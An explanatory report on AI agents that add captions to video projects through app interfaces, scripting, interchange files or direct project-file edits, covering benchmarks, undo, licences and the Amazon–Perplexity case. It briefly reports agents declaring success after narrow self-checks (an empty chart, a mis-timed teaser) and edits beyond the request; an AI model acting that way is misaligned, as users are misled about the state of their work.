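# AI agents that edit users' files directly inside third-party apps: reliability, permission and undo

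## Agents, apps and project files

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools repeatedly, with little or no human input between steps. Most people who use agents today use them to write code, but agents can also change work kept in another company's app, such as a contract in a word processor or a video in an editing program.

Suppose a person has edited a video and tells an agent, "add captions to my video". Captions are short lines of text, each with a start time and an end time. The agent first gets the spoken words and their times, either from a transcript the app has already made or by running speech recognition on the footage. It can then add the captions to the project in four ways, which differ in what the agent acts on and how much of the work the user can see.

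### Four routes to the same captions

The most familiar way, the interface route, is for the agent to use the app's windows and controls as a person does. In its simplest form, the harness (the program that runs the agent's tools) takes a screenshot, the model picks a point on it, and the harness clicks or types there and takes another screenshot. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second form, which uses accessibility functions that developers built for screen readers and other assistive technology. The app supplies a tree of its controls, with the role, name, value, state and supported operations of each, so the agent can press a button by name without finding it in a screenshot. Content that an app draws for itself may be missing from the tree. A video timeline might be drawn this way, so the agent may have to fall back on screenshots for part of the job.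 A successful call shows that the command reached the control, but the caption may still be missing.

The user can watch more of the work with this route than with the others. Captions appear in the timeline one after another. The agent adds them with the same commands the user would have picked, so the app's own checks apply and its Undo command normally works on them. The process can be slow, and the user may have to avoid using the mouse until it finishes.

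Some apps also offer commands to other programs, and an agent that uses them takes the scripting route. DaVinci Resolve, a video editor from Blackmagic Design, runs scripts written in Lua and Python. According to a 2022 copy of Blackmagic Design's *Resolve API Readme*, scripts can by default be started from a console window inside the app or from the command line. The user can restrict this to the console or extend it to the local network, and Blackmagic gives a security warning about access from outside the app. Robert Niessner, a member of the company's user forum, noted in the thread *Creating Scripts for DaVinci Resolve* (2023) that a test version of Resolve 18.5 included a new command to create subtitles from a timeline's audio. With that command, a few lines of script can carry out much of the request.

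Automation Agent connects agents such as Codex and Claude to an open Adobe Premiere project. Its developer writes in Digital Production's *Automation Agent for Premiere* (2026) that Premiere's programming interface does not yet give direct access to the text of a caption track, so the tool handles captions as SRT files, a plain-text subtitle format. An agent that works through scripting edits the live project, but it can use only the commands that the app's maker provides. The user sees the result appear without any pointer movement, and whether Undo can reverse it depends on how the maker built the command.

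The third way is to edit an interchange file, which is a file in a documented format that an app exports and imports to exchange projects with other software. Final Cut Pro, Apple's video editor, uses FCPXML, which is tagged plain text. According to Apple's *Use XML to transfer projects in Final Cut Pro for Mac*, the user selects a project, chooses Export XML, picks a "metadata view" (which determines what information goes into the file) and a version of the format, and saves. The agent then adds the captions to the text. On import, Final Cut Pro generates clips, events and projects from the file. According to Apple's *Content and Metadata Exchanges with Final Cut Pro*, another program can also send such data through Apple events, the Mac's system for messages between programs. This means nobody has to click through the import by hand.

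Here the agent edits a text file outside the app's own storage, and the user doesn't see the edit until the app imports the file, reading everything through its own code. The file can carry only what its format can describe. Object tracking, for example, requires FCPXML 1.10 or later, so a project with tracked objects could lose its tracking data if it is exported in an older version and then reimported.

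The remaining route is to edit the project file, which is the file or bundle of files where an app stores the user's edits. Because it is stored on disk like any other file, the agent can open it without the app, work out how it represents a caption, and add two hundred captions with one short script. No window changes while the script runs, so the user finds out whether the captions are there when the app next reads the file. None of the app's editing code has run by then, so nothing has checked whether the new captions fit the rest of the project, and the app's undo history has no entry for them.

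### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or click a button; the harness does that. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known products of this kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the values to run it with. The harness may first show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow the action. Then it runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which makes the next call. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session, until the task ends or the user stops it. For the captions, the first call might list the project folder, the next might read the project file,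 and a later one might start the speech recognition.

Harnesses offer two kinds of file tools. Built-in tools perform fixed operations such as reading, writing and searching. A shell tool runs any command the user could type in a terminal. The harness carries out the built-in operations itself, so it can refuse a write to a particular folder. With a shell command, it can check only the text, and the program the command starts may do much that the text does not show. Tools can also come from outside the harness. For example, Automation Agent connects to Codex or Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching tools to models.

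A local agent runs on the user's own computer, normally with the user's own access rights. Operating systems mostly grant access by account, so a program the user starts can delete the same files the user can. An agent asked to caption one video can usually also write to the footage, every other project on the disk and personal documents such as tax returns. A harness can narrow this access by applying its own rules or by running commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach.

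### What a project file holds

Video editing programs store edits separately from the footage, an approach called nondestructive editing. Apple's *Media files and clips in Final Cut Pro for Mac* explains that the clips in a project only point to the media files, so trimming a clip changes its information in the project without changing the recording. According to Adobe, a Premiere project file stores information about sequences and assets, such as transitions and audio mixing, and records edits as the user works. Premiere does not alter the source files, and on export it encodes a new video that incorporates the edits. An editor can therefore try several cuts of an interview without duplicating the large media files.

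So a project file consists largely of references and numbers, and an agent needs those numbers even for something as simple as a caption. Take a clip that starts 12 seconds into a recording and sits 40 seconds into the finished video. A word that falls 15 seconds into the recording comes at 40 + (15 − 12) = 43 seconds in the video, and that is where its caption belongs. In general, a word at time *s* in the recording lands at

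*t* = *p* + (*s* − *a*) / *v*

where *a* is the point in the recording at which the clip starts, *p* is the clip's position in the finished video and *v* is a constant playback speed (1 for normal, 2 for double). If the editor cut the word out, it has no place at all. A transcript of the recording supplies *s*; only the project supplies the rest. The developer of Automation Agent makes the same point without the algebra in Digital Production: a transcript alone does not tell an agent which part of a clip the edit uses, or where that part lands.

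References can also become outdated. According to Adobe's *Relink media in Premiere*, a Premiere project stores each media file's current location and up to two earlier ones, and if the file is at none of them, Premiere has to search for it.

Projects and footage are sometimes stored together. Final Cut Pro keeps its projects in a library, which Apple's *Intro to libraries in Final Cut Pro for Mac* describes as a set of events, something like folders, with a database file that tracks where everything is. The media can be stored outside the library or inside it, and Apple's *Final Cut Pro User Guide for Mac* calls media stored inside "managed media". An agent that writes inside a library with managed media is working next to the original recordings.

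### What the app does with the file

When the user opens a project, the app reads the file into memory, and the user then works on the version in memory. Apple's *NSDocument*, the reference page for the code that macOS provides for document-based apps, distinguishes the document, which is an object in memory, from the file, where its data is stored. Apple's code doesn't interpret the data, so the app's developer has to write the code that turns it into clips and captions. That code is also the natural place to check the data, because it can return an error instead of a document if the contents make no sense.

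Each edit changes the version in memory and adds to an undo history. Apple's *Core App Behaviors*, an archived guide from 2012, explains that each basic operation that can change the document also records its opposite. When the user corrects a caption from "Helo" to "Hello", for example, the app puts an instruction to restore "Helo" on a stack. Undo runs the top instruction on the stack, while the app records the reverse for Redo.

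This undo scheme depends on every change being recorded. Apple's example is a drawing program that can undo a resize but not a deletion. If the user resizes a shape, deletes it and then chooses Undo, the program tries to resize a shape that no longer exists, which may do nothing or may crash the program.

Undo covers changes made through the app's own code, and sometimes only the recent ones. In Final Cut Pro, users can undo changes made since they last opened the app, according to Apple's *Save and back up projects in Final Cut Pro for Mac*. If an agent writes captions into the library while the app is closed, undo can't remove them, because its history starts when the app is next opened.

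Saving writes the edited document from memory back to disk, and many apps now do this without the user starting it. Final Cut Pro saves all changes automatically. For Mac apps in general, Apple describes "autosaving in place", in which the app writes a new file and then moves it into the place of the old one, often enough that the window and the disk effectively match. The app also keeps the file's last-known modification date, so it can detect whether another program has changed the file since. Apps that run on several operating systems may have their own code for this, and the details vary, but apps usually read the file, edit it in memory and write it back.

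### Three parties and three questions

The user wants captions added and the rest of the video left unchanged, and loses the most if the project no longer opens. The agent's maker (OpenAI for Codex, Anthropic for Claude Code) wants the agent to finish the job, and decides which tools the harness offers and when it shows an approval prompt. The app's maker controls the file format and the commands that other programs may use. It has reason to care whether an agent edits the file directly or uses those commands, since a user with a broken project may well blame the app.

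An app's maker can also withdraw access it has given to outside tools. AutoSubs is a captioning tool that works with Resolve through scripts. According to its release notes in VideoHelp's *version history*, part of the tool broke when Blackmagic tightened the sandbox for Lua scripts in Resolve 21.1.

Adobe makes both Premiere and an agent for it. According to Adobe's *Premiere AI Assistant overview*, the assistant can create caption files. Its edits appear in the open project while the user keeps working, and Premiere records them in its undo and history lists, so the user can step back through them like their own edits. The assistant can be set to ask permission before every action, only before it writes to disk or generates media, or never. Premiere provides none of this to another company's agent that edits the project file directly, so that agent's maker has to build a substitute or do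 without.

Whatever the route, the finished edit can be judged separately on whether it is correct, whether the user permitted it and whether the user can reverse it. A correct caption edit puts the right words at the right times in a project that still opens. A permitted edit makes the change the user agreed to and no others. An edit can meet one of these standards and fail another. The captions may be perfect in a project where the agent has also replaced the title font without being asked. A user may approve a change that then puts every caption half a second late. A bad edit does little harm if the user has an untouched copy of the project. Without an earlier version, even a correct, approved edit can leave the user stuck if they decide next week that the video looked better without captions.

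## Which route agents take, and what the app's maker allows

Users who ask for captions seldom say how to add them, so the agent has to choose a route. Hybrid Computer Use, a paper by Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, explicitly gives its agent this choice. If a request names only an outcome, the agent may use any general-purpose route to it, and naming an app does not by itself rule out other routes to the same result. Under that rule, an agent asked to "add captions to my Final Cut project" may click through Final Cut Pro or run a script that never opens it. The agent must use a particular method only if the user insists on it, the method is itself the point of the request, or the user wants to see something on screen at the end.

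In practice, then, the route depends on what the model finds easiest and on what the app's maker has left open.

### Why agents leave the interface

Suppose a video needs 200 captions and each one takes four actions in the app: choosing the caption command, typing the words, setting the start and setting the end. An agent that takes a screenshot after each action would have 800 images to interpret. The tools from Wang and colleagues accept up to 64 actions per call, so batching would reduce the job to 13 calls if nothing unexpected happened in the middle of a batch. A script can do the same work in a loop, which stays the same length however many captions there are.

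Long sequences of actions also give the agent more chances to get stuck. *ASIL* (Xie and Chen, 2026) describes a LibreOffice spreadsheet task in which the clicking agent used up its steps repeating a paste shortcut. An agent with structured access to the same spreadsheet finished the edit with one command.

Dragging is also imprecise. If a ten-minute video fills a timeline 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.4 seconds, or ten frames at 25 frames per second. The agent can zoom in, which takes more steps, and some apps have a box for typing the time. In a file, the start time is a number, so the agent can set it to exactly 43 seconds.

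File edits are also easier to check. When no running app has a file open, Wang and colleagues tell their agent to edit it through the shell, using a library that understands the format, because such edits are exact and the agent can verify them by reading the file back as structured data. When a document is open, they tell the agent to use the app. After a file edit, the agent can count the captions and compare every start time with the transcript in a second or two. To do that on screen, it would have to scroll through the timeline taking screenshots.

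Agents often leave the interface when they can. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, 2026) describes a model trained to mix clicks with shell commands. On OSWorld-Verified, a set of everyday desktop tasks, shell commands made up 40.7% of the model's actions and appeared in 92.0% of the tasks. On the longer workflows of OSWorld-v2, the figures were 55.1% and 98.2%, partly because more of those tasks involve merging files or processing tables. The counts include commands that only search or check, so they overstate how often the model changed a user's work from outside the app. The model tended to stay in the interface for an app's native controls, such as a media timeline.

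The route varies by model. When Wang and colleagues gave four models the same desktop tools, GPT-5.4 made 80% of its desktop calls through the accessibility functions, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% of its calls with screenshots and the mouse. The same caption request could easily take a different route after the user switches models.

### What the comparisons measured

Researchers were already using MCPWorld in 2025 to measure how agents combine clicks with tools made for particular apps (listed as earlier work in *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 studies use much stronger models, but they examine related questions and don't directly compare free-form edits to a project file with clicks in the app.

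Wang and colleagues studied which desktop tools work best for an agent that already has a shell. They ran GPT-6 Astra on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop workflows, once with their own tools and once with CUA Driver, an open-source alternative. The model earned 72.37% of the available credit with their tools and 68.82% with CUA Driver. With their tools, it averaged 78 tool calls per task instead of 112 and 38 minutes instead of 48, at the same cost of ten dollars. It fully completed 32.4% of the tasks with their tools and 31.5% with CUA Driver, a difference of about one task.

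The other main result is closer to a comparison of routes. Claude Opus 5 completed 35.19% of the tasks with the combined tools, compared with 31.43% on the benchmark's official leaderboard, where most systems work from screenshots. The cost per task fell from $28.43 to $22.67. The two runs used different harnesses as well as different routes, so the route may account for only part of the gain.

More shell use did not always go with better results. With a later version of the tools, GPT-5.4's score on the older OSWorld tasks rose from 65.8% to 70.1%, while its shell commands fell from 15.1 to 8.5 per task and its calls to the desktop tools rose. Several things changed between the versions, including the instructions, so this doesn't prove that fewer commands helped, but it is evidence against the idea that a good agent clicks as little as possible. When Wang and colleagues removed the screenshot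 and mouse tools and left the accessibility functions and the shell, GPT-5.4's score stayed within its normal variation, though it needed about 12% more steps.

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that click through an app with agents that use commands, and restricted each kind to its own actions. They wrote 440 tasks in 18 apps and gave both kinds the same goal, starting state and checker. The clicking agents saw only the screen. The command agents could change things only through app commands, mainly those of CLI-Anything, a project that wraps existing desktop apps in command-line tools. They could use the shell to look around, but their prompts forbade direct edits to files and databases. Otherwise the study would have measured how well a model writes code to get around the app.

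| Agent | All tasks passed | Video and streaming | Documents | Spreadsheets | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (GPT-5.4) | 59.1% | 60.5% | 51.3% | 61.1% | 456 s |
| Original commands (GPT-5.5) | 48.2% | 60.5% | 64.1% | 47.2% | 188 s |
| Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) | 69.3% | 86.8% | 56.4% | 41.7% | 163 s |

The first two rows are stronger evidence for clicking than they seem, because the clicking agent ran on the older model. GPT-5.4 itself passed only 24.3% of the tasks when it had to use the commands. In their original state, the commands could reliably produce only 37.6% of the results that the checkers looked for. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs of the command agent and traced 93.8% to commands that were missing or did not work as described.

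So they repaired the commands and ran the test again, which gave the third row. The repair used the checkers' own requirements as a guide. That makes 69.3% an upper bound on what better commands could achieve, and no user could install that agent today. Even so, the video column is striking. Clicks and commands tied at 60.5% before the repair, and commands led by 26 points after it. (The column covers Shotcut, a video editor, and OBS, a recording and streaming program, so it isn't purely about editing.)

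One task in the study, which closely resembles adding captions, required agents to put four named chapter labels on a track in an Audacity project. Every clicking agent succeeded using the app's own label commands, but every command agent failed because the commands available to it did not reliably create the label track in the saved project. The result was reversed for a four-page draw.io diagram. The command agents created the pages and shapes directly, while the clicking agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. The number of objects and the quality of the available commands both seem to matter more than whether the work looks visual.

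Xie and Chen come closest to testing the file route. They built structured interfaces for 15 apps, including the video editor Kdenlive. Six of the interfaces read and write the app's files, four use its scripting and five use a network service. GPT-5.4 passed 81.6% of 380 tasks through these interfaces and 6.6% with screenshots and clicks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 81.2% and 26.6%, respectively.

These gaps partly reflect how the test was set up. In the main test, only the agents with structured access received hints drawn from the checker. The hints explain a little of the difference. On a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 29 with them and 26 without. The choice of tasks explains more. On 60 easier tasks, the pass rate for clicking rose to 15.0% for GPT-5.4 and 53.3% for Sonnet 4.6. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of tasks by clicking.

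The agents in *ASIL* also had help that an ordinary agent lacks. People had studied each app beforehand, worked out how to reach its data and reviewed the operations the agent could use. An agent that opens an unfamiliar project file on a user's disk has to do all of that itself. Structured access achieved the 81.6% after careful preparation, so improvised edits shouldn't be expected to do as well.

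Giving an agent a shell can even make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues added one to four existing agents, and all four lost accuracy on OSWorld, by 2.5 to 11.5 points. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 38.8% to 18.4%, and took fewer steps only because it failed sooner. After training on examples of both clicking and shell use, the same model reached 53.6% in 14 steps, against 50.4% in 22 steps for a version trained only to click. These are mostly small open models, and the largest commercial ones probably need less training. GPT-5.4 already sent about 60% of its tool calls to the shell in tests by Wang and colleagues.

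### What a passing score leaves out

All of these scores depend on a checker, which normally examines the result for what the task asked for. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) check each task with a script that opens the saved file and tests that task's requirements. They validate the script by confirming that it accepts a correct file and rejects files with errors in what the task required.

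That procedure doesn't require the checker to examine the rest of the file. A caption checker built this way would count the captions and compare their words and times, so the project would still pass if the agent had also reset the title font or lost a colour correction. Benchmark designers can add tests that everything else stayed the same, but they have to think of what to test, and many things in a project file can go wrong.

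This gap probably makes the file route look better than it is. A caption command in an app changes only captions, while a script that reads a whole project and writes it out again can damage any cut or effect in it, including ones the script's author didn't know were there. Two routes with equal scores may therefore have done very different amounts of damage.

The agent's own checks can be just as narrow. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a spreadsheet task in which an early version of the model used one script to create a chart and a second to count the charts. The model stopped when the count came to one, although the chart was empty. After further training, it reopened the spreadsheet in the app, looked at the chart and fixed the problem. With the training, the share of runs in which the model made a change by command and then checked it in the interface rose from 40.2% to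 52.4%.

Parsing gives good evidence of a caption's wording and timing but poor evidence of how it looks. A caption can have the right text at the right time and still cover the speaker's face. Wang and colleagues likewise instruct the agent to parse a saved file to check its contents, but to take a full-size screenshot to check appearance or layout.

### What app makers offer and block

An agent can use a scripting route only if somebody has built one. According to Wu and colleagues, most desktop apps have no general-purpose command line, and the existing ones often cover little beyond import and export. Many apps do have a scripting interface for programmers, and its quality clearly affects how well agents perform. Wu and colleagues ran 255 tasks on four releases of each of six apps, with two models. Agents did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 pairings of app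 and model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 33% to 65% on QGIS, a mapping program. Its makers had added clearer descriptions and commands that do more in one call, presumably with human programmers in mind.

On a larger set of 368 tasks, another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 68.5% using the makers' own scripting interfaces. Its score rose to 72.3% with simple commands that Wu and colleagues generated from the running apps, but was 17.4% with the CLI-Anything commands. The researchers were testing their own system against a rival, but the gap is still a strong reason for an agent to look for the maker's interface before trying an outsider's.

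Video editors offer less complete access. Besides FCPXML and Apple events, Final Cut Pro supports workflow extensions, which let other developers add panels to the app. In *API vs Accessibility*, a question on Apple's developer site, a developer posting as James wanted to duplicate a project at several frame sizes, as the app's Duplicate Project As command does. He read the documentation for all of these interfaces and found no supported way to do it. FCPXML could create the differently sized projects, but Apple's documentation says that XML exports leave out Magnetic Masks, which isolate a person or object in a shot. His prototype instead uses accessibility functions to operate the menu command.

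One developer may have overlooked something, but the lost masks are a problem for captions too. If an agent exported such a project as FCPXML, added captions and imported it again, the project would have excellent captions but no masks, and an agent that checked only the captions would report success.

Premiere and DaVinci Resolve have official scripting, within the limits described earlier. An agent asked for subtitles will therefore tend to use a different method in each of the three editors: a subtitle command in Resolve, an SRT file in Premiere, and in Final Cut Pro either an export that may lose data or the app's own menus.

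Some people have stopped waiting for makers to add commands. FCP Cafe (2026), an enthusiast site, reported in April on FCPBridge, an unofficial add-on that loads its own code into Final Cut Pro and lets a language model call the app's internal functions. Its developer says it can add a thousand markers at scene changes instantly. Because the edits run inside the app, they avoid some of the risks of rewriting its files. But Apple has not published those functions for outside use, so an update could change or remove them without warning. An earlier tool by the site's author altered Final Cut Pro in similar ways. He says Apple hated it, and he later dropped many of those features.

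A maker can also close the file route. JianYing, the Chinese counterpart of the video editor CapCut, no longer saves new drafts (its name for projects) as plain text. An agent could edit an older draft with ordinary text tools, but to edit a newer one it first has to reverse-engineer the app's encoding, which is a much bigger step than a user asking for captions may realise. Xie and Chen say their method can't reach functions that exist only in apps with no readable file, scripting or service. An agent has to use those functions through the screen.

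Licences are a separate obstacle, since they can forbid things that the software makes possible. The developer of FCPBridge, quoted by FCP Cafe, argues that US law protects reverse engineering for interoperability and that Apple's licence cannot override it. He cites section 1201(f) of the US copyright code, which is an exception to the ban on breaking technical locks around copyrighted works. But a licence is a contract, and whether someone has breached it is a different question from whether they have broken that ban. The developer also says there is no precedent for Apple disabling a user's account over a modified app. This may well be true, but he is promoting his tool, and the claim is more about Apple's past conduct than about users' rights.

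Adding lines to a readable file on the user's own disk involves no decoding and no change to the app. Decoding a closed draft or loading code into the app comes much closer to what a clause against reverse engineering or modification would cover. Terms vary between products, but the user has normally accepted them, so an agent that uses either of these methods may expose the user to legal risk, even if the user only wanted captions.

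### When the user agrees and the operator does not

An agent that has a user's permission to act for them does not automatically have permission from the company that runs the service. The most prominent dispute over this difference is between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

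In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Perplexity had probably broken the law because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not the account holders had. According to Mondaq, she relied on an earlier case, Power Ventures, and on a letter in which Amazon had told Perplexity to stop.

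The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that injunction on 4 August and sent the case back to the lower court (Smith, 2026, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*). The court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its hacking claim because the users of Perplexity's tool, not Perplexity itself, "accessed" Amazon's computers in the legal sense, as McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls it the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may legally use online platforms. On 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

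The court's reasoning concerned who was accessing the site. It did not find that a user's consent replaces Amazon's, so the decision doesn't establish that a user's permission is enough. The decision was also about a temporary ban, and the lawsuit continues. Amazon also alleges that the assistant broke its terms of service, and a company can have that complaint even if nobody has hacked anything.

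The case also concerns a website, Amazon's store, which runs on Amazon's computers. A Final Cut Pro library on a user's disk involves only the user's own computer, so an agent that edits it may break a licence or ruin the project but doesn't enter anyone else's system. The dispute is more relevant to apps that keep projects online, where the agent has to sign in to the maker's servers to make a change.

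### Users' control and makers' limits

The first argument for users is that the footage and editing decisions belong to them or their clients, and the project file only stores that work. If the app has no command for what the user wants, another program may be the only practical way to do it. Makers can also have a commercial interest in keeping other agents out. Adobe, for example, sells an assistant for its own editor. Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, which agents, in Perplexity's words, "don't have eyeballs" to see. The appeals court showed some sympathy for the wider argument. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s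 AI Agents* reports that civil liberties groups had asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

Makers also have good reasons for limits. Malicious programs can use the same access as helpful agents, and both Amazon and Blackmagic have raised security concerns. An undocumented project format is part of an app's internal workings, and the maker needs to be able to change it without consulting everyone who has written a script for it. A maker blamed for a corrupted project may also have no record of what the agent did.

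These reasons justify steering agents away from the raw file, but they are much weaker reasons for offering no alternative, because people will still want to automate the app. James turned to the accessibility functions when the documented interfaces ran out, and the developer of FCPBridge went further and loaded code into the app. A complete set of official commands would probably protect projects better than a closed format. Agents improved markedly when Zhou and colleagues filled the gaps in the agents' commands, and again when app makers improved their own commands. If an editor had a command that created a caption, checked it and recorded it for Undo, an agent would have little reason to open the project file.

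## How an agent edits a video project by rewriting its file

ScreenFlow is a Mac program for recording a screen and editing the result. Simeon Griggs, a developer, asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to caption a ScreenFlow video by writing the captions directly into the project. His account describes each step, including the failures, the worst of which appeared only when ScreenFlow tried to use the edited project.

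### Captions for a ScreenFlow video

A ScreenFlow project is a bundle, a folder that the Mac displays as a single file. The agent looked inside and worked out how ScreenFlow represents an edit. Then it transcribed the audio to get the words and their times, and wrote the captions as new clips into a copy of the project.

The hard part is working out the format, because the project holds an object graph, a long list of entries that refer to one another. The entry for a title might refer to separate entries for its text, font and position, and each of those might refer to others. To add a caption, the agent has to work out which entries it needs and what each must contain. The best guide is usually a piece of text that the app itself added to a project, because the agent can follow its references and copy the pattern.

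At first, ScreenFlow crashed when opening the project Griggs's agent had edited. Later the project opened, but ScreenFlow could not save it. This could easily be worse for a user than a crash, since someone who sees a normal timeline may work for an hour before finding out that none of the work can be saved.

A project can open but fail to save because the app uses different code for opening and saving. Saving goes through every object in the project, including some the app may not have needed until then. A caption that lacks a value used only for saving could look fine on screen and still stop the save.

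Adding 137 captions also increased the project from about 3,600 entries to about 27,600, or roughly 175 new entries per caption. The fix was to let the captions share objects. For example, if every caption uses the same font, all 137 can point to a single font entry. Extra copies are easy to miss because every reference still points to an existing entry, but counting the entries reveals them. Sharing too much is also a risk, because if two captions pointed to the same text entry, correcting one could change the other.

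### Why times must fall on whole frames

A file can be perfectly readable and still break one of the app's rules. ScreenFlow stores times in units of 1/3000 of a second, so in a video at 30 frames a second, each frame lasts 100 units. Speech recognition takes no account of frames. If it puts the start of a caption at 2.345 seconds, the agent gets

2.345 × 3000 = 7,035 units

which is 70.35 frames. No frame starts there, so the caption has to move to frame 70, at 7,000 units. It then appears about 12 thousandths of a second early, which no viewer will notice.

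The value 7,035 looks valid because the file needs a whole number there, and any program that can read the file will accept it. The rule about frames is in the app's code, so checking that the file is well formed won't reveal that rule. The agent might notice that the existing times are all multiples of 100, but that pattern holds only at 30 frames a second. At 25, a frame lasts 120 units. At 29.97, a common rate whose exact value is 30,000/1,001, a frame lasts 100.1 units, so most frames don't start on a whole unit.

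Rounding a caption's start and duration separately can also make it overlap the next caption. Suppose a caption runs from frame 70.6 to frame 108.2, where the next one begins. The start rounds to 71 and the duration of 37.6 rounds to 38, so the caption ends at frame 109. The next caption's start rounds to 108, so the two overlap by a frame. The agent can avoid this by rounding the start and the end, then subtracting to get the duration.

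People who write scripts for Final Cut Pro have for years run into the rule that a clip's duration must be a whole number of frames. FCPXML, the app's interchange format, writes times as fractions of a second so that frame rates like 29.97 can be represented exactly. Chappell (2017), in *FCPX calculates video duration differently to QT7 and AV Foundation*, describes generating markers for a clip at 23.98 frames a second. He gave the clip's duration as 29760/24000 seconds, and Final Cut Pro reported that it was not on a frame boundary. Baker (2017) replied that a frame at that rate lasts 1001/24000 of a second, and 29,760 is not a multiple of 1,001. The duration was therefore about 29.73 frames, and the script should have rounded it up to 30 frames (30030/24000 seconds) or down to 29.

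When Chappell imported the clip by hand and exported it from Final Cut Pro, the app wrote a duration of 892792/720000, which is also 29.73 frames. The app seems to apply the rule to some values and not others, so an agent that tried to infer the rule from the app's exports could easily get it wrong.

The timing error can be tiny. In Marc's *Error importing project XML*, Final Cut Pro rejected a duration of 6286/600 seconds and gave similar errors for 26 more clips. If his project ran at 29.97 frames a second, that duration is about half a millisecond short of 314 frames. Some program had probably rounded the correct length to the nearest 600th of a second.

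FCP Cafe says the format confuses even ChatGPT, though that remark may predate the current models. An agent can easily do the arithmetic by writing a script, but only if it knows the rule.

### CapCut's drafts

A CapCut draft is easier to read than a ScreenFlow project because its main file is JSON, plain text in which every value has a name. capcut-cli, an independent command-line tool, edits this file directly. Its developer, Rene Zander, built it for language models as well as people.

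The tool's page explains why editing drafts by hand goes wrong. ByteDance, CapCut's maker, hasn't documented the format. Times are in microseconds. A clip on the timeline is a "segment" that points to a "material" stored elsewhere in the file, so changing a caption means finding its segment and following the pointer to the material. The file is JSON, and the caption's text is inside a long string that is itself a JSON document, so a quotation mark in the caption needs escaping twice. If an agent escapes it once, the outer file still parses, and the error only appears when something tries to read the inner string.

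With the tool, the agent names a caption and gives the new words, and ordinary code edits the file. This is much safer than having a model work out the format again for every job, because the developer can fix a mistake once for everyone. But the tool can still have bugs. Older builds of capcut-cli wrote tracks in the order in which the commands had run. CapCut layers tracks by their order in the file, so some users opened their projects to find the layers scrambled, even though the file could be valid and have every clip at the right time. Newer builds sort the tracks into a standard order on every save, with text on top. That fixes the bug, but it might also rearrange a project whose editor had deliberately put a title behind something.

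An agent can also add captions as the wrong type of object. The tool's `caption` command creates CapCut captions, while its command for importing a subtitle file creates ordinary text segments. The two may look alike on screen, but CapCut's caption functions may not work on text segments, and the user might notice only when trying to restyle all the captions at once.

Zander says the tool keeps working when ByteDance updates CapCut because it doesn't use a private programming interface, but the draft format it edits is also private, so an update could still break it. The tool sorts app versions into supported, untested and known to be broken. It can detect JianYing's newer encrypted drafts but can't open them. The user has to close the project before the tool edits it, or CapCut may overwrite the edit.

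The page includes what it presents as a real transcript of Claude Code using the tool. The user asks for a 30-second teaser starting at the climax, around 4:12. The agent finds a clip that runs from 4:12 to 5:00, says it will centre the teaser there, and cuts from 4:00 to 4:30. The teaser therefore starts 12 seconds too early and isn't centred on the climax. The tool correctly reports success after each edit because the file is valid, and no format check can catch this kind of mistake.

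CapCut now offers its own connection to ChatGPT and Codex, through which the user can open the CapCut editor and adjust the timeline. For an agent with access to it, this connection is probably a better first choice than editing the draft file.

### What interchange files lose

An agent doesn't have to guess when it edits an interchange file, but the file may not describe the whole project. For example, FCPXML leaves out Magnetic Masks, which kept James from using it. Apple's *Add Magnetic Masks in Final Cut Pro for Mac* confirms this omission.

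Standke (2011), in *FCP X XML*, quotes Apple's warning that FCPXML 1.0 "does not describe all possible data" and is no substitute for the project file. A day later, in *Lossy XML round-trip*, he reported raising a clip's volume by 3 decibels, then exporting the project and importing it again. The volume change was lost. The format has expanded a lot since then, so this loss may have been fixed long ago, but the masks show that the warning still applies.

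Some of the loss happens when a project moves between apps. LumaTouch's *What parts of my project will transfer when using the XML Export* explains that some features of its editor, LumaFusion, don't transfer to Final Cut Pro because they have no equivalent there. Autodesk says its FCPXML export turns wipes and other transitions into dissolves. A substituted dissolve may be harder to notice than a missing transition, because every cut that had a transition still has one.

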